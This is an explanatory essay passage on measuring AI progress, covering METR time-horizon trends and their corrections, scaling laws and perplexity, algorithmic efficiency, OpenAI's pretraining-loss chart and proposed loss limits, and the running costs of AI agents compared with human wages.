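Starting the trend later captures a recent change of pace but leaves fewer models, so each error has a larger effect. If the newest model's measured horizon is twice its true value, correcting it removes one doubling. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 there are between 12 and 13 doublings at the 196-day pace, so removing one lengthens the doubling time by about 9%. From GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to Opus 4.5 there are about six at the 89-day pace, so removing one lengthens the doubling time by almost a fifth. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no range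 for the trend since 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. Growth since 2024 rises from about 10 times a year in one column of doubling times to 17 in the other, although the AI models are mostly the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

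ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time barely changes under reanalysis applies to errors that affect all models alike, but the corrections in METR's March 2026 note mostly affect the newest models. When people time themselves on a task, 80% of their attempts are within a factor of about three of its true length. So the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models able to complete them. Correcting for this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes.

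These corrections make the recent pace look much slower. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months by METR's standard estimates. With the correction for task lengths, it doubled every 5.5 months, and without the public tasks, every 10 months. METR warns against relying on the corrected figures because they require guessing what perfectly measured tasks would show. In April, Lee concluded that nobody could yet say whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

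### Which models go on the chart

METR normally fits its trends to models that set a record when they came out. This suits questions about the frontier, but it favours lucky measurements. If ten equally good models each have an independent error of up to a factor of two, the best result will typically be about 1.7 times too high. The real effect is probably smaller, because METR tests the models on the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared. Luck mainly raises the whole line, but it can also make the line steeper if METR tests more models each year than the last, because a lucky result becomes more likely.

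Companies also have unreleased models, and including them can change the apparent trend. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI), Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that reading is untenable once internal models are added. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times at Anthropic since October 2025. An earlier company document gave 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

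### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. It fitted them to the earlier models only, measured how well they predicted the models of the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is a much harder test than fitting all the data at once, because a curve with many adjustable numbers can follow past results closely and still predict badly.

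Progress on the first three measures had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Epoch AI reached broadly the same conclusions when it used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only record-setting models, and when it turned the records into daily values in two different ways. One of these drew a sloping line from each record to the next, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. However, none of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test could find a speed-up but not an S-curve.

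On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on such conditions in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. But the WeirdML data cover only about one year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

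### Did the tests change instead?

A rival explanation, which Lewis suspects, is that the tests changed along with the models. Suppose an old model makes mistakes on 10% of steps and a new one on 5%. On one-step questions, the odds of success roughly double, from 9:1 to 19:1. On 20-step problems, the chance of success rises from 12% to 36%, and the odds quadruple. If researchers switch from short questions to long reasoning problems, the same improvement per step can look about twice as large in log-odds, which is close to the speed-up that Epoch AI found.

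Something similar could happen within METR's tasks, because most of the longer ones require many actions in a row. Models that improve steadily at each action would start to gain faster once they reached the longer tasks. METR's equation can't correct for this, because it has a separate slope for each model but not for each task.

WeirdML V2 fits this explanation, since it is a single benchmark and shows no speed-up, but Epoch AI gives reasons to treat it as weak evidence. However, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives each task its own slope, as in educational testing, and with the older models added, the trend still bends visibly around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. Differences in slope therefore probably don't explain the whole speed-up, unless the real curves for long and short tasks also have different shapes.

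Researchers could settle the question by testing models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of short and long problems, and measuring the pace of progress separately for each. If progress sped up on both, the change would be real and fairly general. If it sped up only on the long problems, and by no more than the multiplication of steps predicts, the speedup would come from how the tests work. A larger speedup on the long problems would mean that newer models had become better specifically at sustained work. This comparison is difficult because old models become unavailable. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

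The answer also affects how long we should expect the trend to last. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend whose causes we don't understand will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the trend would be expected to last another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. But under this rule, the count starts when the trend last changed shape. If progress sped up in 2024, the current trend was only about two years old when the essay appeared, and the chance of another change within two years rises to 50%. That change could be a slowdown or a further speed-up.

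### A forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she started from the trend since 2019 and raised her estimate because growth might have become faster. Seven weeks later, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she called the forecast much too conservative. METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year.

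By November, METR's figure of about a working week was at the top of her January range and less than half of her revised guess. The trend since 2023 came closest, giving 45 hours by the end of the year, while the trend since 2019 was too slow and the trend since 2024 too fast. METR had changed its tasks again, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, extrapolation gave roughly the right size of increase. Most of the error came from the choice of starting date for the trend. Starting from 12 hours in February, the trend since 2019 gives about 38 hours by the end of the year and the trend since 2024 gives about 150. The March revision also probably relied too much on one very uncertain measurement.

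Cotra also gives a reason why past growth may be a poor guide for much longer tasks. Debugging a single error is hard to divide between several people, but most projects that take months are collections of shorter tasks. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, their measured horizon might rise sharply even if they got no better at the shorter tasks. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

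## How much of the progress comes from using more training compute?

A chart with dates along the bottom doesn't show how much more training compute developers use each year. Epoch AI estimates that the figure for the largest models has grown four to five times a year since about 2010. If compute C grows by a factor of 5 each year and some measure of ability y grows by a factor of g, then

y = a · C^k, with k = ln(g) / ln(5)

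If compute also grows exponentially, an exponential in time becomes a power law in compute, which is a straight line on a log-log chart. METR's doubling time of 196 days gives a g of 3.6 and a k of about 0.8, so ten times the compute goes with a time horizon about six times as long. A doubling time of four months gives a k of about 1.3, so ten times the compute goes with a horizon about 20 times as long.

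This calculation counts gains from everything else that improved in the same years, including training methods, as gains from compute. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers train many models of different sizes in the same way and compare how well they predict text.

### Loss and perplexity

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the later stages that turn the model into a useful assistant are called post-training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score the predictions, using the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. We give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate", which is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 2.3 if it is 10%. The average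 of this score over all the tokens in a text is the model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. When developers spend their compute well, the relationship is roughly

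loss = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the compute, which would take more than eight years at fivefold growth a year.

The formula can't hold forever, as Kaplan and colleagues recognized, because it implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. No model can always guess the next word, since a writer could often have chosen another one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind therefore included a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

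loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E is the floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69. They also disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to use extra compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about five times as large and trained it on about twice as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about three. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test.

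Porian and colleagues (2024) traced most of the disagreement between the two papers to details of the earlier paper's experiments, such as leaving out the computation in a model's last layer and not adjusting the training settings to each model's size. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a chart and found that the published formula fitted it badly. Error ranges as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and there had probably been fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues' new estimate of the floor was 1.82.

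The table shows how a floor affects the loss. Both columns start from a loss of 2. The second uses the corrected formula, in which the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.178.

| Training compute | Loss with no floor, exponent 0.05 | Loss with a floor of 1.82, exponent 0.178 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 1.91 |
| 2,500 | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.84 |

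With a floor this high, no amount of compute can halve the loss, so even "a million times" is too optimistic. But the gap above the floor halves with every 50-fold increase in compute, which takes about two and a half years if compute grows fivefold a year. Returns that look terrible when we measure loss from zero therefore look fairly good when we measure it from the floor, because a percentage change depends on where the scale puts zero, as it does with temperatures in Celsius.

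### Ord's scaling paradox and Altman's logarithm

Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) starts from the exponent of 0.05. Companies had treated the scaling laws as a reason to spend more, because the laws showed that extra compute reliably helps. Ord pointed out that, by the same laws, it helps only a little. On his account, AI improved quickly because companies increased their resources by enormous factors, even though the technology gains little from each increase.

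OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the returns in a similar way a few weeks later. In his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025), he wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". In symbols, that is

I = k · log(R)

Here, I is intelligence and R is resources, so resources must grow exponentially for intelligence to grow linearly, as in the earlier example with training data. For intelligence on this scale to double every year, resources would have to grow from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Altman was still optimistic because he also claimed that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He and Ord therefore roughly agree on the resources each step requires but disagree on its value. Altman gave no scale for intelligence and no data for his claim about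 value, so his formula is a rule of thumb rather than a scaling law.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) examines reinforcement learning (RL), the post-training method that taught models such as o1 to reason at length. Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts and estimated that the gain from using 10 times as much compute when the model answers would take about 100 times as much compute in RL training. He concluded that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations would need about a million times as much RL compute.

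The early increases took relatively little compute because this stage was so small. If it began at 1% of all training compute, two tenfold increases would only double the total, but a third would bring the total to 11 times its starting level. If developers have already made those early increases, further gains from this source should slow down. However, Ord's slopes come from one mathematics exam and from charts without numbers on the compute axis. In the year after he wrote, neither METR's time horizons nor the ECI showed the slowdown he expected, although better methods could have made up for weak returns to compute.

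### How a small fall in loss can be a large gain

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or depend on arbitrary choices. In a computer program, a model can predict closing brackets and repeated variable names without understanding what the program does. Suppose understanding matters for one token in a hundred, and the probability of getting those tokens right rises from 5% in an old model to 90% in a new one. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.029. For a model with a loss of 0.9, that is a drop of about 3%, yet a programmer would notice the difference immediately.

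Small differences in loss also add up over long passages, as they do in tasks with many steps. If the loss falls by 0.15 per token, the probability of producing a given 100-token passage rises by a factor of e^15, or about 3 million. The thresholds found by Du and colleagues show that such a gain in ability can occur within a narrow range of loss.

But the same fall in loss can also mean very little. An average reduction of 0.029 could come from a model that has learned a company's habits of indentation and naming, and so gives the correct token about 6% more probability than before on half of the tokens. The averages alone don't distinguish this model from the one that learned to understand programs. Ord is right that lowering the loss takes a lot of compute, but the result can still be very valuable, as his critics say. To judge how valuable it is, we have to test what the models can do,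 and those tests have their own problems of scale.

### Getting more out of the same compute

Developers also find better methods, such as new model designs, cleaner data and more stable training settings. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute these methods need to reach the same performance. If a 2026 model reaches the same loss as a 2025 model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

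Researchers rarely find two models from different years with the same loss, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. In this law, each unit of model size and data counts for more every year. The paper found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

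Other estimates are higher and less certain. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the gain at about 6 times a year, with a range of 1 (no gain) to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60 times a year for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in compute needed to match a level of ability that somebody has already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on the answers of stronger models. A company at the frontier can't do that, so MIRI's figures don't measure how quickly the frontier becomes more efficient.

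Researchers multiply compute by efficiency to get effective compute, the amount that a developer would have needed with the old methods. If compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times. Because the factors multiply, we have to take logarithms to divide the credit between them:

share of compute = ln(5) / (ln(5) + ln(3)) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59%

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from more compute | Share from better methods |
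|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 5 times | 100% | 0% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% | 53% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% | 71% |

Compute accounts for about half of the growth under the two central estimates, and for anywhere from less than a third to all of it across Epoch AI's whole range.

### When better methods need more compute

The calculation assumes that a better method saves the same percentage of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could explain less than a 10-fold gain. Their survey of other innovations accounted for a further factor of less than 10.

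Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM networks it replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. With such effects included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the frontier, most of it from the switch to transformers. Progress had been far slower for small models.

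Suppose the gap above the floor shrinks as C^−0.10 with an old method and as C^−0.15 with a new one, where C is training compute, and the two methods are equally good at 1 unit of compute. The old method would need 1,000 units to match the new method at 100 units, so the new method is ten times as efficient at that scale. To match the new method at 10,000 units, the old one would need 1,000,000, which is a hundredfold difference.

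In this example, the credit depends on the order of events, even though the final model is the same. If a developer first increases compute from 1 to 10,000 units and then switches methods, compute contributes a factor of 10,000 and the method a factor of 100, so compute gets 67% of the credit on a log scale. If the developer switches first, the new method gains nothing at 1 unit, and the later increase in compute gets 100%. Shares such as 59% or 47% are therefore useful as rough descriptions of the past, but they don't predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. Researchers also need compute to find and test better methods, so a halt would probably slow efficiency gains too.

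### Three years of better models with little change in loss

Compute for the largest pretraining runs hasn't grown smoothly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, until GPT-5 used less for pretraining than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Following the old pattern would have taken about 10^27 calculations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would occupy at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 specialized chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, which it also needed for experiments and serving customers. A 100-fold increase every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. Spreading the same increase over three years requires almost fivefold annual growth, which he considers ambitious but perhaps feasible.

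In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave outsiders their first view of how the loss had changed. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of its base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it holds back from training. The table includes one figure from Microsoft, which used the same test.

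| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

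(The last column is e^−loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities.)

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a chart of pretraining loss would have shown almost none of that growth. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning before answering greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity.

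The loss then began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a fit of two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a bend in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one. The later line can't continue for long, because it would take the loss from 0.76 to zero in about five years.

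OpenAI attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only slightly to AI doing the research, but it doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 points lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, the speed-up would come from larger training runs. If they lay below it, better methods would have contributed.

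Without those numbers, we can only estimate the increase in effective compute from the loss, and the result depends on a floor that OpenAI says it doesn't know. Suppose the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as C^−0.154, where C is effective compute. This exponent follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents for ordinary text. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take 3 times the effective compute with no floor, 19 times with a floor of 0.5, 73 times with a floor of 0.6, and about 3,400 times with a floor of 0.7. The next step, from 0.76 to 0.70, would take 1.7 times with no floor, 5.5 times with a floor of 0.5, and 21 times with a floor of 0.6. It would be impossible with a floor of 0.7, because the loss would have to reach the floor. OpenAI expects gains in perplexity to shrink near the floor while each one brings a larger leap in intelligence. That may be true, but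 it is hard to test, because a slowdown in the loss would be compatible with faster, slower or unchanged progress.

### Could the speed-up come from the measurement?

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts this but notes that the test uses little held-out data. One possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 8% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.99 instead of 0.91. The switch could hide progress after GPT-4 and make the early part of the line too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI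 division, suggests that companies report loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code would overstate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and found that the three results were strongly correlated. This makes it less likely that extra training on code explains OpenAI's curve, but Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models.

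### A speed limit based on loss

OpenAI proposes that companies pace AI development by setting common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promising not to cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI systems. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

A limit on how low a model's loss can go covers better pretraining methods as well as larger runs, while a limit on training compute covers only larger runs. If efficiency triples every year, a fixed compute limit allows three times as much effective compute each year. But a common loss limit is hard to define because companies use different data and tokenizers, and they might find ways to raise a model's loss without making it less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes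 the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, since it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable. It is also not known in advance which abilities appear at which loss. OpenAI says it was not clear beforehand that strong mathematical ability would appear at a loss of 0.76, and thezvi adds that the ability and that loss may have coincided simply because everything was improving at once.

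Post-training could also continue under such a limit. To estimate how much that matters, Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the pace (range 35% to 75%) remained with loss held fixed. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

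Larger pretraining runs account for only roughly a quarter of the progress in these models, if lower loss accounts for the other 48% of the gains and more compute supplies 47% to 59% of the growth in effective compute behind it. The true share of training compute is probably higher, because reinforcement learning also uses compute and Ivanov's calculation counts its effects as gains at fixed loss. The estimate may not apply to frontier companies, since open-weight developers can train their models on the answers of stronger ones. If a limit on loss took effect, companies would move money and researchers into post-training, which could make progress there faster than it was in Ivanov's data.

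## Does the growth in task length survive when running costs are counted?

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, regardless of what each attempt costs. If models managed longer tasks only because testers spent more and more money on each attempt, task length could keep doubling while the newest agents became less and less cost-effective. To find out whether this is happening, we have to compare the cost of an agent's work with the cost of a person's.

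### The cost of a success

If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, a customer who keeps trying will need 1/p attempts on average, so

cost of a success = C/p

Erol and colleagues (2025), whose work METR (2026) cites in a note on ways to measure model ability, call this the cost-of-pass. To compare it with human labour, we divide by what a person would charge for the same task:

cost ratio = C / (p · w · t)

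Here w is the person's hourly wage and t is the number of hours they need. The agent is cheaper when the ratio is below 1.

Suppose a task takes a programmer 8 hours at $120 an hour, or $960. An agent that costs $300 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $600 per success, a ratio of 0.63 to the programmer's cost. But someone has to check which attempts succeeded. If each check takes the programmer half an hour, an attempt costs $360 and a success costs $720. If each check takes an hour and a half, a success costs $960, the same as having the programmer do the task.

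The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That can be badly wrong when p is an average over different tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at half of the tasks and 10% of attempts at the other half. Its average is still 50%, but a success costs $333 on the easier tasks and $3,000 on the harder ones, for an average of $1,667. A customer who could tell the two kinds apart in advance would give the harder ones to the programmer and pay $647 on average.

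Retrying also becomes expensive on tasks much longer than the agent's horizon. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours, and each attempt costs a tenth of what a person would charge, whatever the task's length. The agent stops being cheaper than the person when its chance of success falls to 10%. With Ord's constant failure rate, that happens when tasks reach 40 hours. With the Weibull curve and a k of 0.6, it happens at 89 hours, and with METR's curve and a β of 0.6, at about 470. The last two figures may be too optimistic, because both curves mix easy tasks with hard ones, and retrying doesn't help much with the hard ones.

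### When rising costs are harmless

Agents can cost more to run on longer tasks without becoming a worse deal, because people also charge more for longer tasks. In the table, the agent from the first example has a successor with four times its horizon. A person would charge $3,840 for the 32-hour task.

| Cost per attempt on the 32-hour task | Cost of a success | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $300 (unchanged) | $600 | 0.16 |
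| $1,200 (4 times as much) | $2,400 | 0.63 |
| $4,800 (16 times as much) | $9,600 | 2.5 |

METR's chart would look the same in all three cases. In the second, total cost grows as fast as task length, so the agent is exactly as competitive as before. The third is the only case in which the longer horizon costs more than most employers would pay.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord suspected that the third case might be correct. He noted that over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If computation per token grows in proportion to model size, computation per task grew about 400 million-fold, while the horizon grew only several thousandfold. Cheaper chips and better methods offset some of the increase, but nobody had published how much.

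### Reading hourly costs off METR's chart

Ord wanted to calculate each model's hourly cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need for that task. He asked METR for its spending data but learned that he couldn't use it to calculate this. METR lets a model keep working until its performance stops improving, and sometimes for much longer, so the total spending can be many times the amount needed to get the result.

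He turned instead to a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. It shows the time horizon that several models reach at each level of spending, on logarithmic axes. The human line rises steadily, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten, because beyond some point extra spending hardly lengthens the tasks they can do.

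On a chart like this, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines are further to the left. For each model, Ord found the cheapest such line that touches the curve, and called the point where they meet the model's sweet spot. That is where the model gives the most task length per dollar. (Ord also describes it as the point where diminishing returns set in. On an S-shaped curve they set in earlier, but this doesn't affect his figures.)

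To mark where the plateau begins, he chose the point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. There, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He calls this the saturation point and acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary. These are the hourly costs he read off:

| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
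| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | not given |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | not given | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at 1.5 hours |

The costs are per attempt, and half of the attempts fail at the 50% horizon, so a success costs twice as much as an attempt. The cost ratio per success is therefore about 0.2 for Grok 4 at its plateau, 2 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and almost 6 for o3 on its longest tasks.

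GPT-5 costs about $10 per attempt at a 45-minute horizon and $240 at a two-hour horizon, so a horizon 2.7 times as long costs about 24 times as much. Across models, Ord found that those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses of AI agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

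Ord listed several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covers only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. Some curves jump at the end because some models give their answer only at the last moment, which makes it hard to see where their plateaus begin. He was also puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than those of Anthropic and xAI. METR had apparently estimated their prices from the price of the older o1, and the true costs could be several times lower. If the estimates were three times too high, o3's cost would fall from $350 to $117 per hour, slightly less than the engineer's.

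Ord found the same correlation in a later METR chart that includes more models and counts tokens instead of dollars. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller on that chart, which supports his suspicion about the prices. But a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model, so the chart can't show how hourly costs differ.

### Does the gap widen?

Ord's correlation compares models with different horizons, many from different companies, while his conclusion is about change over time. In his own figures, GPT-5 came out after o3 and has a longer horizon, yet its hourly cost near its peak was about a third of o3's. Both models come from OpenAI, so an error that affected all of the company's prices equally wouldn't change that ratio. One pair of models can't establish a trend either, but it shows that a longer horizon doesn't have to cost more per hour.

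Another reason for the high costs at the plateau is that METR wants to measure the best performance a model can achieve, so it reports a point on the curve where extra spending buys very little. If spending on GPT-5 were capped at $13 per hour of human work, its horizon would be 45 minutes instead of two hours. That is a loss of 1.4 doublings, or about ten months of progress at METR's old pace of seven months per doubling.

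If every horizon shrank by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same and the trend would run ten months late. Counting costs slows growth only if the same cost limit shrinks newer models' horizons by a larger factor. For example, if the limit halves one model's horizon but cuts the horizon of next year's model to a quarter, horizons grow twofold that year instead of fourfold. Ord's prediction that practical uses will fall further behind requires such a widening gap. To test it, researchers would need cost curves for models from several years that apply the same limit relative to human wages and include failed attempts.

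Extra spending can't explain all of the growth in task length, because older models' curves on Ord's chart flatten below the horizons of the best models, and no affordable budget would close the gap. McFadyen and colleagues (2026), whom METR quotes, found that gains between generations come mainly from "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in a study of simulated cyberattacks that METR also quotes, thought that newer models were probably both using fewer tokens for the same progress and getting further.

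Better reliability lowers the cost of a success even when attempts don't become cheaper. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the success rate of OpenAI's coding agents on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35%. If attempts are independent, the average number needed per success fell from 7.7 to 2.9, so each attempt could have become 2.7 times as expensive without raising the cost of a success. OpenAI cautions that its staff may also have changed which tasks they give to agents.

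Total spending is a poor guide to the cost ratio, because it can rise when agents become better value and people use more of them. In the same report, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, up from $1,500 in September. The heaviest-using tenth spent about $23,000 a day. But researchers were also running many more agents at once, and the agents' working time had grown elevenfold, from half an eight-hour day per researcher to 5.7 such days.

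Ord's evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one he makes. A model's longest tasks can cost 10 to 100 times as much per hour as its best-value ones, and at their peak some 2025 models may have cost more per hour than a person. Hourly costs may also be rising steadily from one generation of models to the next, but his chart doesn't establish that.

### The budget at which people become cheaper

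In July 2026, METR (2026) introduced a measure that includes cost from the start. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person, given the same amount of money, achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better on small budgets, because they make quick progress and then stall, while people do better on large ones. METR says that its time horizons don't fully specify how much agents may spend. This matters little if an agent stalls well before its spending reaches the cost of a person, but it becomes important if the agent is still improving at that point.

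The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then had agents try to beat a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting point when METR ran them again. The apparent gains were random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, and at $3,000 the agent and the person would each achieve a speed-up of about 1.2%.

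This rise in ability remains after METR counts the cost of everything the agents used. It has no doubling time because it started from zero, and it comes from a single problem that people had already optimized heavily. METR doesn't know whether the companies had trained their models on that problem. The Decoder called the early results underwhelming but noted that newer models could change that assessment.

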